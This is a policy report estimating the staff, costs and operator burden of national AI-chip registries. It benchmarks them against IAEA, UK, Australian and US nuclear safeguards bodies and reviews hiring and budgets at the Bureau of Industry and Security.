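| IAPS, with government overseers | $4.3–6.7 million | 840 visits | $5,100–8,000 |

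The cost per check in the CNAS program falls by almost 90 percent between the first two rows because nearly all the costs are fixed. The staff, equipment and swap-out chips cost $10.82 million whether BIS makes 500 checks or 5,000, and each check adds only $200. Budgeting for a large program at $21,800 per check, the figure for 500 checks, would therefore overestimate its cost many times over, while budgeting at $200 per check would leave out the fixed costs.

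The $2,400 check covers one mailed-in chip, while auditors on a $3,000 visit can see a whole site. But each visit covers only one site, whereas 5,000 mailed-in chips could come from anywhere in the registered stock.

A thorough visit would also cost much more than the IAPS figure of $3,000. If an auditor costs $300,000 a year and spends 100 days in the field, each field day costs $3,000, including preparation and reports. At that rate, a visit by three auditors for three days would cost $27,000.

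At that price, 840 visits would cost about $23 million a year, which is nine times the IAPS estimate but only about 0.045 percent of the chips' purchase price. Audits would still be cheap compared with the hardware, but a staffing plan based on $3,000 visits would leave the registry far short of auditors. Auditors on quick visits are also easier to fool with dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

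The planned visits would cost the small host about $930 per chip tested and the large host about $3,400, because each visit includes 29 item checks at the small host and only 8 at the large one. Auditors at the large host spend most of their time counting servers and checking records, so the higher figure does not mean that its visits are less efficient.

### Baker's comparison with the IAEA

In 2023, Baker compared the burden of inspecting AI chips around the world with the burden that states already accept from the IAEA, using three measures. Baker did not give a budget in dollars, but concluded that the burden would be lower or roughly similar, where "roughly similar" means less than ten times larger.

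| Measure | IAEA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year | 2,900 | Similar, with 100–1,000 large data centers |
| Items examined a year | about 165,000 | 58,000–580,000 |
| Output lost to interruptions, as a share of world output | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The first measure is the number of inspections. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, and presumes that far fewer hold cutting-edge AI chips. If there were 1,000 sites, 2,900 inspections a year would allow almost three visits to each. If the number of sites grew too fast, governments could limit it by requiring permits.

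The second measure is the number of items inspectors examine, relative to the size of the world economy. Baker's IAEA figure combines 25,000 seals with a rough guess of 140,000 items in nuclear inventories. For AI, Baker assumes a stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that requires 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The usual sampling formula gives 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year, which is between one-third and three and a half times the IAEA figure.

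Baker's assumed stock of 2.5 billion chips is more than 100 times Epoch AI's recent estimate of 20.2 million. With 20.2 million chips and a violation that needs 10,000, the formula gives about 4,700 checks a year, or 3 percent of the IAEA's number. Baker deliberately chose a high figure for the stock to show that growth in chip production would not make inspections unmanageable. Doubling the stock again would double the checks, but Baker argues that the world economy would have to grow about as fast to pay for the chips.

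The third measure is lost output. Nuclear energy sales make up about 0.4 percent of world output, and Baker assumes that inspections stop each plant for two days a year, a loss of 0.002 percent of world output. For AI, Baker assumes that inspectors examine 0.023 percent of the chips each year and that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day. The loss would be 0.006 percent of world output if AI chips produced everything in the economy, and 0.00006 percent if they produced 1 percent of it.

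Baker describes these as back-of-the-envelope calculations that readers should not treat as robust predictions. They assume that inspectors can verify production at chip factories without stopping it, and costs could be much higher otherwise. The inspection system Baker outlines includes cameras, monitoring at factory exits and vehicle tracking, but the three measures exclude this equipment.

The comparison is more useful for judging whether a treaty is practical than for setting a budget. It suggests that inspections would not be an unprecedented burden. But "less than ten times larger" could mean 3,000 inspections a year or nearly 29,000, and a treasury would need a more precise figure.

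### Missing posts and equipment

The estimates leave out much of the work that a national registry would have to do. CNAS's estimate for the full program has no separate item for the registry's software, although CNAS expected setting up the registry to be the main expense of the pilot.

CNAS recognized that inspections alone would not be enough, and in the same paper it asked Congress for about $57 million a year in extra funding for BIS. The registry and its inspections would take $10–12 million of this. The other $45 million would pay for the data, analysts and enforcement agents that CSIS had recommended for export controls in general. The $11 million figure alone therefore leaves out the cost of investigating any discrepancies found.

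The estimates cover some legal work, since CBO's includes writing regulations. But none has an item for court warrants or for defending penalties that operators contest. They also omit the engineers and meters for measuring power use.

The published estimates also leave out the cost of searching for undeclared sites, which random checks of registered chips and audits paid for by importers would not find. If analysts produced one lead a month that justified a full site visit, the visits alone would cost about $324,000 a year.

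Based on the planning figures, the omitted legal staff, power engineers, security staff and analysts would fill 7–11 posts in the small host and 14–25 in the large one. At $300,000 per post, they would cost $2.1–3.3 million a year in the small host and $4.2–7.5 million in the large one. Even the low ends of these ranges exceed the cost of the field auditors, which would be $1.2–1.5 million in the small host and $3.6 million in the large one.

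### What operators would pay

Operators also have costs, because their staff have to file returns and escort auditors. The most relevant official figure comes from *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It would have required companies to report large AI training runs and computing clusters every quarter. The threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations per second, which takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, more than an average site in either host has.

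BIS estimated that companies would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 did, each would spend an average of 333 hours a year, or about two months of one person's time. BIS had already put similar questions to companies in a mandatory survey in January 2024, so it had some experience to draw on.

In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), the trade group CCIA wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates the time and resource intensity involved", but offered no figure of its own. It asked for reports once or twice a year, with a short confirmation when nothing had changed, and objected to sending such sensitive information by email, as BIS had proposed. A registry could address the last two points with a secure website that shows each holder its current entries and asks only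 for changes.

The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. It was meant to carry out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as "now-repealed". Companies therefore never filed the quarterly reports, and there is no record of how long the filings would have taken.

The BIS figure is an imperfect guide to a registry. It also covers answering questions about model training, cybersecurity and safety tests, which a chip registry would not need. But a registry would require every serial number, and monthly rather than quarterly returns. The next table starts from 333 hours for each main site, and assumes 20 hours a year for each small cluster and two escorts for each three-day visit.

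| Operators' hours a year | Small host | Large host |
|---|---|---|
| Returns from main sites | 2,700 | 20,000 |
| Returns from small clusters | 800 | 8,000 |
| Escorting auditors | 1,300 | 5,000 |
| Total | 4,800 | 33,000 |

At $100 an hour, this work would cost operators about $0.5 million a year in the small host and $3.3 million in the large one. If CCIA is right that returns from the main sites take three times as long, the totals rise to about $1 million and $7.3 million. Either way, the cost is below 0.02 percent of the chips' value, assuming $40,000 per chip.

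Interruptions to computing are harder to price because the cost depends on how many other chips stop during a check. CNAS expected little disruption, since data centers already replace far more failed chips than its program would remove. Suppose each of the 920 yearly checks takes one eight-chip server out of use for two hours. At $2 per chip-hour, operators in either host would lose about $29,000 a year. If each check instead stopped 100 chips for a full day, as Baker assumed, they would lose $4.4 million a year. Operators can keep the loss near the lower figure by moving jobs to spare servers before the auditors start. A large training run is the difficult case, because removing one server without a replacement can stop thousands of others.

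There is no official estimate of what stronger security measures would cost companies. CBO concluded that the Chip Security Act's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold in US law for a major mandate. But this estimate covers only companies that don't need an export license and would have to give the government information on request. CBO did not count audits or location trackers that BIS imposed as license conditions, because US law doesn't treat license conditions as mandates. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have required an analysis of what such measures would cost.

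## Checking the estimate against the IAEA and national nuclear regulators

The posts estimated so far total 16–23 for the small host and 37–52 for the large one, excluding managers and general administration. Nuclear safeguards are the best outside check on these totals, because the IAEA and national authorities have done similar work for decades. The estimates are close to the headcounts of comparable nuclear bodies. Cost per inspection is a poor comparison, because the IAEA and a national registry pay for different work.

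### The IAEA's staff, field days and money

IAEA inspectors made nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The term covers ordinary inspections, checks that a plant matches its declared design, and visits to other places under wider access rights. In 2024 the IAEA had 1,388 facilities and other locations under safeguards and made 3,155 verifications, which took 14,777 days in the field.

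The IAEA's 2023 summary gives staff, work and money for the same year, so it is a better basis for ratios. The table compares it with the agency's 2022 figures and assumes 275 inspectors in both years.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards staff | 858 | 848 |
| In-field verifications | 2,975 | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 14,066 | 14,302 |
| Regular budget plus extra contributions | €152 million + €26 million | €162 million + €28 million |
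| Staff per inspector | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Field days per inspector | 51 | 52 |
| Field days per verification | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Cost per verification | €60,000 | €61,000 |

Published counts of inspectors differ. The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) describes a core group of about 275 who regularly go into the field, and an IAEA brochure has "over 275". The 350 in the title of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* may include people who hold inspector status but seldom travel. The lower count is the right one for calculating field days per inspector, because the IAEA Bulletin reports that around 280 inspectors spent a combined total of more than 14,600 days in the field in 2021, or about 52 days each. Dividing the 2023 total by 350 would give only 41.

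Counts of total staff also depend on the definition. An older IAEA brochure lists 918 "staff and contractors", while the 848 for 2023 are described only as staff. A third measure, approved posts, usually gives the highest count. According to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), 199 of the 1,335 regular professional posts across the whole agency were vacant in June 2025, partly because budget limits had delayed hiring. At the same 15 percent vacancy rate, a registry with 52 approved posts would employ about 44 people.

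All these budgets are in euros. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) converts euros to dollars at one to one for planning, which can mislead American readers. At the average 2024 exchange rate, the 2023 cost per verification was about $66,000.

The cost has probably risen since then. The regular budget for nuclear verification was €171.4 million in 2025, or about €57,000 per verification, up from €52,000 on the same basis in 2023. Member states have frozen the budget at that level for 2026 and 2027, although the IAEA estimated it needed 3.8 percent more each year to keep up with prices.

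### Why an IAEA verification costs 22 times as much as an IAPS visit

IAPS estimated that each visit by a private auditor would cost about $3,000. At this report's planning rates, that pays for one auditor for one day. The next table compares this kind of visit with the IAEA's figures for 2023.

| | $3,000 visit | IAEA verification | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field days per visit | 1 | 4.6 | × 4.6 |
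| Total staff per inspector | 1 | 3.1 | × 3.1 |
| Field days per inspector per year | 100 | 52 | × 1.9 |
| Cost per staff member per year | $300,000 | $243,000 | × 0.8 |

The four effects multiply to a factor of about 22, which accounts for the whole gap. The gap comes from longer visits, fewer field days per inspector, and the two other people the IAEA employs for every inspector it sends out. Pay does not explain it, since the IAEA spends less per person than the planning figure.

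A registry could do without most of the IAEA's laboratory work. In 2024, the IAEA collected about 680 samples of nuclear material and 633 environmental samples, which are cotton cloths that inspectors wipe over surfaces to pick up dust. It analyses samples at its own laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and shares the work with 26 others around the world. Auditors can identify most chips on the spot, so a registry needs only a workbench for examining suspected fakes. It could pay a university laboratory in the rare cases that require cutting a chip open.

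IAEA staff also spend time evaluating states, and a registry needs a small version of this work. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a group of specialists works out how each state could obtain material for a weapon and how long each route would take. They assign the most inspection effort to short routes and to the most sensitive material. Several levels of management and a committee then review the plan.

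A registry's analysts would do this for one country. They might list ways for chips to leave, such as false failure reports, theft from a warehouse and resale by a bankrupt cloud company, and then direct extra checks to the quickest. The one to four analysts already in the estimate could do this alongside their other work. A treaty partner would want to do its own evaluation, but would presumably pay for it.

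A registry, like the IAEA, has to pay for equipment. In June 2025 the IAEA's safeguards department had about 55,600 items of equipment, including computers and laboratory instruments, which had cost more than €259 million, or nearly €190,000 for each location under safeguards. By coincidence, the meters for an average site in the small host would cost a similar amount, $200,000.

The IAEA also expects that from the late 2020s, replacing its equipment will cost more than the funding it has received for this in the past. A registry can avoid this problem by saving for replacements from the start. If its meters last ten years, the small host should set aside $160,000 a year and the large host $1.6 million.

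International travel explains less of the gap than one might expect. The whole IAEA plans to spend €18.2 million of its 2026 regular budget on travel. Even if safeguards inspectors used all of it, that would be only about €6,000 per verification. Inspectors' travel time adds more to the cost than their fares do. The IAEA's count of field days includes travel and rest, so its inspectors spend fewer than 52 days a year at the sites. Most of a registry's auditors would travel within one country and could spend more of their working year on inspections.

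The gap is larger when central administration is included. The IAEA budgets €94.6 million for management and administration in 2026, separately from the €171.4 million for verification. Verification accounts for half of the agency's other spending, and adding half of the administration budget to it would raise its regular budget by 28 percent. The same increase would raise the 2023 cost per safeguards employee from $243,000 to about $300,000, which matches the planning figure for a registry. An office inside a ministry could share the ministry's administrative services, but an independent authority would have to buy its own.

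The IAEA also receives help that its accounts do not fully show. Its regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, but developing new capabilities depends heavily on voluntary funding and in-kind help, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. For example, outside laboratories analyzed about 80 percent of its environmental samples in 2021. For 2026, the IAEA lists €51 million of verification needs that its regular budget does not cover, equal to 30 percent of that budget.

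A registry is unlikely to have donors like these, so it would have to develop its own methods for detecting fake chips or share the cost with other countries' registries.

### The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation

The closest national comparison for the large host is the UK's safeguards regime, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) built after the country left Euratom. The government's planning figures for 2022/23 imply about 36 full-time posts and £11 million a year. About 15 of those posts were for accounting, which leaves about 21 for inspections, assessments and other work. The regime has about as many main accounting areas as the large host has sites, but fewer small holders.

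The large host's 37–52 posts are a little above the UK's 36, partly because the large host needs four engineers for power meters and two for location checks. The UK regime has no close equivalent of either role. The high figure also includes six people to watch the IT system around the clock. Without these posts, the range would be 31–40.

The UK's cost per post is higher than the planning figure of $300,000. Dividing £11 million by 36 posts gives about £300,000, or nearly $400,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The difference may come partly from IT and the overheads of an independent regulator. The UK figure suggests that $300,000 is too low for a registry that has to run all its own services.

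ONR's total headcount would be a bad model for staffing a registry. The regulator employs more than 600 people, but most work on the safety and security of nuclear sites, and less than 6 percent work on the safeguards regime. A government that copied the total would hire at least eleven times as many people as the large host needs.

During the UK regime's fast start, staff costs were only 58 percent of the money ONR received for the regime in the two years to March 2021. The rest went on IT and other costs. By comparison, salaries and benefits make up 74 percent of the IAEA's regular budget for 2026. A new registry's non-staff costs are therefore likely to be unusually high until its IT system is working.

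The UK is also a useful comparison because, as a nuclear-weapon state, it has an agreement under which the IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities. At the rest, the UK has to rely on its own inspectors, as a chip registry would at every site.

### Australia's small office

The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) is a better comparison for the small host. It is part of the foreign ministry and for many years had fewer than 20 staff. Its staff keep the country's nuclear material accounts, issue permits, inspect permit holders and help IAEA inspectors gain access. The same staff also carry out Australia's duties under the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. A separate agency regulates reactor safety, so ASNO's headcount needs no adjustment to exclude that work.

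Australia has only one site with an operating reactor, at Lucas Heights in Sydney, along with a few uranium mines and many small permit holders. ASNO therefore has very many staff per major site. Even a small office needs people who know the law, understand the accounts and can inspect, as well as cover for each of them when they are away. The small host needs 16–23 posts for the same reason. At $300,000 per post, an office of 20 would cost $6 million a year, though ASNO's actual cost per post may be lower because it shares the ministry's services.

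The small host would be at a big disadvantage compared with ASNO, because its chip registry would have no outside inspectors unless a treaty provided them. IAEA inspectors also visit Australia, so ASNO does not have to convince other countries on its own. Sharing staff between treaties, as ASNO does, would also be harder, because a chemical weapons inspector is unlikely to know how to test a server.

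ASNO also tracks exported uranium, much as the registry the US has considered would track exported chips. Australia sells uranium only to countries that agree by treaty to keep it in peaceful use and account for it, and ASNO relies on their reports to track the material. This takes few staff because the buyers' national authorities keep detailed accounts and the IAEA inspects them. A country that exports chips could not run such a small office until the buying countries had registries of their own.

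ASNO's small size also depended on a stable workload. Australia now plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and the IAEA reports that it is discussing with Australia how safeguards would apply to their fuel. A few new sites or a new type of work can overwhelm an office of 20, while a larger authority could move people from other tasks. The small host should expect similar trouble if a company announces a data center as large as the host's eight existing sites combined.

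### The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a poor guide to how many staff a compute registry needs, because it does a very different job. It reviews reactor designs, licenses plants, regulates radioactive materials used in medicine and industry, and stations resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Its spending per employee does support the planning figure for the cost of a post. In fiscal year 2024 it had a budget of about $944 million and roughly 2,900 full-time equivalents, or about $325,000 each.

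The US has nuclear power plants at about 54 sites, so the NRC has roughly 54 posts per site. At that rate, the large host would need more than 3,000 people. Even two resident inspectors per site would mean 120 in the large host, ten times its planned number of auditors. Reactors warrant permanent inspectors because an accident could harm people far away. A chip registry looks for missing chips and can rely on meters and surprise visits instead.

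Keeping nuclear accounts takes far fewer people. The US accounting system, which serves both the NRC and the Energy Department, had about as many staff as the UK's but covered up to five times as many holders. The staff needed therefore seems to depend little on the number of holders.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, and auditors can settle most discrepancies without waiting for laboratory results. But chips move around and wear out much more than most nuclear material, so some of the IAEA's labor-saving tools are less effective for them.

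The IAEA saves inspection time with seals. An inspector closes a container with a numbered seal, and if the seal is intact a year later, nobody needs to measure the contents again. The IAEA verified 26,000 seals in 2023. A seal on a working server rack would not last long, because technicians would have to break it to replace each failed chip. At the 5 percent annual failure rate, a rack with 32 chips would have 1.6 failures a year, and about a third of racks would have at least one between quarterly visits. At an average site in the small host, auditors would find around 260 broken seals, nearly all of them broken for honest reasons.

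Seals would work better on pallets of spare servers, retired chips awaiting destruction and electricity meters. Auditors could then skip checking the contents of sealed pallets and spend the time saved on live racks.

Cameras would also be less useful inside a data hall than at a nuclear facility. In 2024 the IAEA had 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities, or about six per facility. They work well over a pond of used fuel, where any movement may be suspicious. In a data hall with 25,000 chips, technicians replace three or four a day and walk past the racks constantly. Placing cameras at loading bays and exits instead would give staff less footage to review. Image recognition software can also help. The IAEA has authorized it at seven facilities in Canada and reports that it substantially reduces the time inspectors spend reviewing pictures.

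The IAEA usually has more time to detect a diversion than a compute registry would, because stolen nuclear material often needs further processing. It classifies a state's route to weapon material as "near term" if it would take two years or less. Stolen chips can be running in another country within days, so a yearly inventory, which is standard at many nuclear facilities, would be too slow as a registry's main check. Meters and location signals matter more for chips because they can reveal a large loss while the chips are still in transit.

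Chips also have short working lives. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by about 2 percent in 2024, and much of it will stay where it is for decades. If data centers replace their chips after five years, a large host with a constant stock would still register 400,000 arrivals and 400,000 departures a year. Each departure gives a dishonest holder a chance to sell chips without reporting the real buyer. Staff who follow retired chips to a reseller or a recycling plant may be as important as those who count the chips in use.

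### Ratios that transfer and ratios that mislead

The next table applies five nuclear ratios to the two hosts and compares the results with this report's estimates. The ratios come from the IAEA, except for the low end of the first row, which comes from the UK. The last row uses the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material needed to make one bomb. The chip equivalent is the size of diversion each host wants to catch, which is 1,000 chips in the small host and 10,000 in the large one. By this measure, each host has 200 significant quantities.

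| Nuclear ratio | Small host | Large host | This report's estimate (small; large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 staff per location | 4–5 staff | 32–37 staff | 16–23; 37–52 staff |
| 3.1 staff per inspector | 12–15 staff | 37 staff | 16–23; 37–52 staff |
| 4.6 field days per visit | 150 days | 550 days | 288; 1,080 days |
| $66,000 per verification | 7 posts | 26 posts | 16–23; 37–52 posts |
| 0.06 field days per significant quantity | 12 days | 12 days | 288; 1,080 days |

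Staff per location is a reasonable check for the large host. The IAEA and UK ratios both give totals at or just below the bottom of its estimated range, even though the two bodies are organized differently. For the small host, the same ratio gives four or five people, too few even to assign accounting and inspection to different staff. A small country should instead start from a list of essential jobs, and ASNO's size suggests that it will need closer to 20 people than five.

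Applying the IAEA's ratio of total staff to inspectors also gives plausible totals for the registry, but partly by luck, because the two bodies' other staff do different work. The IAEA's include laboratory scientists and equipment technicians, while the registry's include lawyers and clerks who process operators' returns. In the nuclear system, national authorities do much of that legal and clerical work at their own expense. The ratio is useful mainly as a reason to avoid a plan with 12 auditors and only three or four people to support them.

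The estimated field days are about twice what the IAEA's average visit would imply. That average includes short visits to small locations, and IAEA inspectors can often rely on seals and cameras to cover the period since their last visit, which a registry's inspectors could not do at first. Cutting the registry's visits to 4.6 field days would also leave too little time for the planned work at the small host, where counting racks and checking chips alone take 42 labor hours, or six field days.

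The three-day visit may even be too short. According to the IAEA Bulletin, an inspection team typically spends half an hour getting through security and meets the operator at the start and end of the day. If security and meetings took 90 minutes a day at a data center, a team of three would lose about 13 person-hours over three days, leaving only 8 for records, spare chips and the write-up. Auditors should do as much of the paperwork as possible before they arrive, and a pilot should measure how long the rest takes.

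The IAEA's 52 field days per inspector can serve as a cautious lower limit for a registry. The planning rate of 100 field days is plausible for auditors who drive to most sites, but no nuclear body examined here provides direct evidence for it. Treaty-grade work might lower the rate toward the IAEA's, since auditors would spend more time documenting their checks for outsiders.

The cost per verification of $66,000 is far too high for the visit alone, which would cost about $27,000. Multiplying it by the number of visits gives too little for the whole registry, enough for only 7 posts in the small host and 26 in the large one. The reason is again that national authorities and operators keep the accounts that IAEA inspectors check. The IAEA acknowledges that its own effectiveness depends largely on the quality of those national systems.

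Field days per significant quantity would be the most damaging ratio to copy, because it would give each host 12 days of inspection a year, barely enough for one visit. Chips lack the physical barriers that let the IAEA protect a large stock of nuclear material with little effort. Much of that stock is used reactor fuel, which is heavy, highly radioactive and hard to move without anyone noticing.

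Ratios per country are no better. Dividing 848 staff by 190 states gives fewer than five each, but more than half of those states have agreements meant for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA spends most of its effort in a much smaller group, and its cameras are in only 33 states. A chip inspectorate would probably also spend most of its time on a few large hosts.

The cost of a post applies better to a compute registry than any ratio based on inspections. A post costs about $300,000 at the IAEA, including central administration, $325,000 at the NRC and nearly $400,000 at the UK regulator. All three organizations pay wealthy-country salaries. A host country with lower wages could spend less on clerks and lawyers, but perhaps not on hardware specialists who could work abroad.

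The IAEA's record is also a reason to be cautious about replacing auditors with remote checks. An older IAEA brochure lists 137 remotely monitored facilities and 13,612 field days for 1,314 locations. In 2024 the IAEA collected data remotely from 167 facilities and spent 14,777 days in the field for 1,388 locations. Field days per location rose slightly, from 10.4 to 10.6, even though remote monitoring had expanded. Remote monitoring may have prevented a larger increase, since the amount of nuclear material also grew. Even so, the large host should not cut its auditors from 12 to 6 until its own remote checks have worked for a year or two alongside the full schedule of visits.

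## Hiring, training and keeping the staff

A staffing estimate gives the number of posts, but qualified people have to fill them before any work gets done. In late 2024, BIS had funding for 585 posts but only about 530 staff, and by April 2026 it had about 430. A new registry starts with no staff, so it has to decide whom to hire first.

### The hiring order

The registry should hire its core legal and data staff first, its lead auditors before the first declarations arrive, and most other staff as operators declare their sites. The dates below are planning assumptions.

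| Start | Who | What happens if they are late |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months before the first declarations | Director, lawyers, heads of data, IT and security | Nobody has to declare chips, and no system can receive the filings |
| 12 months before | Lead auditors, one power engineer | Nobody has tested the inspection procedures or can verify the first declarations |
| 6 months before | Filing staff, first analyst | Unmatched records pile up |
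| As sites are declared | Other auditors, engineers and analysts | Some sites get no visits |

A late law delays everyone else. If the large host had already hired its 12 auditors and the law came six months late, the host would spend $1.8 million on them before they had the right to enter a data center.

Data staff have to settle the reporting format before operators build their reporting software. They also need to be in place when filings begin. The large host can expect about 50,000 reports of new and failed chips a month. If nobody followed up the errors and mismatches, each month would add more than 100 staff days to the backlog, or half a year's work for one person.

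A registry that hires inspectors before the staff who process their findings, because inspections are more visible, can end up with a backlog of open checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) illustrates this risk. BIS approved 642 checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020–2024. Auditors found 99 of them still open in its database, including 23 that nobody had carried out.

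Officers had completed most of the other 76 checks, but the specialists in charge had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows at most ten days for this, and half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS failed to start preliminary investigations in 5 cases and left the Chinese companies in 13 cases off its watch list. Managers learned of the problem only from the audit, and a supervisor partly blamed the database, which can't alert anyone to an overdue check.

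Lead auditors should start a year early so that they can write the inspection procedures, try them at a volunteer's data center and train the other auditors. The small host needs one lead auditor and the large host needs four, one for each team. If auditing started six months after the first declarations, the large host would have logged about 50,000 chips as failed by then, and it would be hard to prove later that a holder had sold some of them.

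The remaining auditors can join as sites are declared, but the registry should advertise the jobs before then. Building permits and grid connection requests usually reveal a large data center at least a year in advance. If one of the large host's four teams were missing for half a year, 15 of its 60 sites would miss a visit.

Security vetting can delay any of these steps. In September 2026, about 250 prospective employees of the US cybersecurity agency CISA were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026). The registry's first employees can draft rules while they wait, because there is no national list of chips to protect yet. Later recruits will have little to do without access to the list, so the registry should start vetting them before their first day.

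### How long an auditor takes to qualify

Nuclear inspectors take a long time to train. New IAEA inspectors typically spend several months on an introductory course before they do much work in the field. Inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually need one to two years to qualify fully, partly because they have to understand how a reactor can fail.

Chip auditors have less to learn than inspectors who judge whether a plant is safe, because they check only identity and location. Six months is a reasonable planning figure for their training. The first two months would cover the law, record checks, electrical safety and practice on real servers. The trainee would then accompany a qualified team on ten visits, which would take about four months because a team makes about 30 visits a year.

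The first auditors will have no experienced colleagues to accompany. They could practice at a pilot site, or spend a few months with the country's customs auditors or nuclear inspectors to learn how to handle evidence and deal with uncooperative operators. They would have to learn about servers separately, perhaps from a manufacturer's repair course.

Training time also adds to the work lost when an auditor resigns. If recruiting and vetting a replacement takes six months and training takes six more, the registry loses a year of work each time an auditor leaves. If 15 percent of auditors leave each year, the large host would need about 14 posts to keep 12 qualified auditors at work, and the small host would need five to keep four.

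### What BIS got from its new posts

BIS is the closest existing comparison for a national compute registry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied its workforce in *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (2025). BIS's funded posts rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, but 104 of the 182 new posts went to an office that looks for foreign threats in US technology supply chains, work that is separate from export controls.

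The unit that handles export licenses gained one post over the period, while the applications it processed rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. The enforcement unit's posts grew by 44 percent and its checks on foreign buyers by 46 percent, to 1,509 a year, so BIS made about as many checks per enforcement post as before. Enforcement staff also do other work, but there is no sign in the figures that experience or better software had made checks much quicker.

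The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives a newer figure of 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Officers posted abroad made about 88 percent of them. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 of these officers in June 2025, which works out at about 135 checks each. One officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, so a single resignation could stop most checks there. A small registry has the same weakness if only one employee knows how to test a server.

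BIS has also struggled to work out how many people it needs. In 2016 it measured its tasks, how often staff did them and how long each took, and it used the results to plan its growth for 2018–2022. GAO found no mention of the plan in BIS's budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS couldn't explain what had become of it, because the employees who had worked on it had left. GAO also asked for the analysis behind a March 2024 assessment, but the material it received did not include the model that produced the numbers.

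BIS officials told GAO that unpredictable funding discourages them from planning more than a year ahead, but a registry that trains its own auditors has to plan its staffing further ahead than that. It should keep its estimates of visits, hours per visit and failure rates in a working model, replace them with measured figures each year, and make sure at least two people can run the model.

### Money, posts and people

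Recent budgets at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) show that an agency can receive much less money than it requests and employ fewer people than its funding allows. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million and 830 posts. Congress provided $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee. This was 78 percent of the request but 23 percent more than the year before.

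The money also came late. President Trump signed the bill on 23 January 2026 (McPherson, 2026), nearly four months after the fiscal year began on 1 October. An agency that can't recruit until its budget passes would have lost those months. The bill lets BIS keep $94 million of the total until it is spent (Congressional Record, 2026). A registry should ask for similar terms, so that it doesn't lose the money for a post when recruitment runs past the end of the fiscal year.

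BIS has requested $450 million and 1,077 posts for fiscal 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents. A summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $414.2 million for BIS. That figure is not final, since the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) text was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

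Meanwhile BIS's headcount had fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024, according to federal personnel data in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics. One of the story's sources said BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July, which would only have roughly restored its 2024 headcount. Filling all 1,077 posts would mean doubling the workforce from that level.

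It is unclear how many posts BIS has filled since. The head of the bureau told Congress in July that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, up from 247 in 2024, but did not say how many were filled (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Later that month, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in a letter how many employees had left since January 2025 and how many BIS had replaced (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS does not appear to have published an answer.

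Many experienced staff left. Bloomberg found that 10 of the 12 most senior jobs in the licensing unit had changed hands since the start of 2025. At least 15 licensing officers had left, along with the director responsible for semiconductor licenses, and an office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff.

Warren's letter links staff losses to slower licensing, which took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. But BIS's annual report gives an average of 60 days for 2024, before most of these people left, so their departure can't explain most of the increase. Bloomberg's sources also blamed a months-long pause in licensing and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler's insistence on being able to review nearly every application. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. Hiring more clerks would not speed up a registry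 if every decision had to wait for one senior official.

In the 2027 request, Kessler asked for $11.7 million for 38 specialized engineers and technical experts, or about $308,000 each, which is close to this report's planning figure of $300,000 per post. The request for the enforcement unit comes to about $480,000 per new post, but that figure is a poor guide for a registry because it covers criminal investigators and officials stationed overseas.

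### CAISI and the price of technical staff

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government, is another small agency that needs scarce technical staff. Its budget is about $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million to do everything the administration's AI plan asks of it. A limited version would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027.

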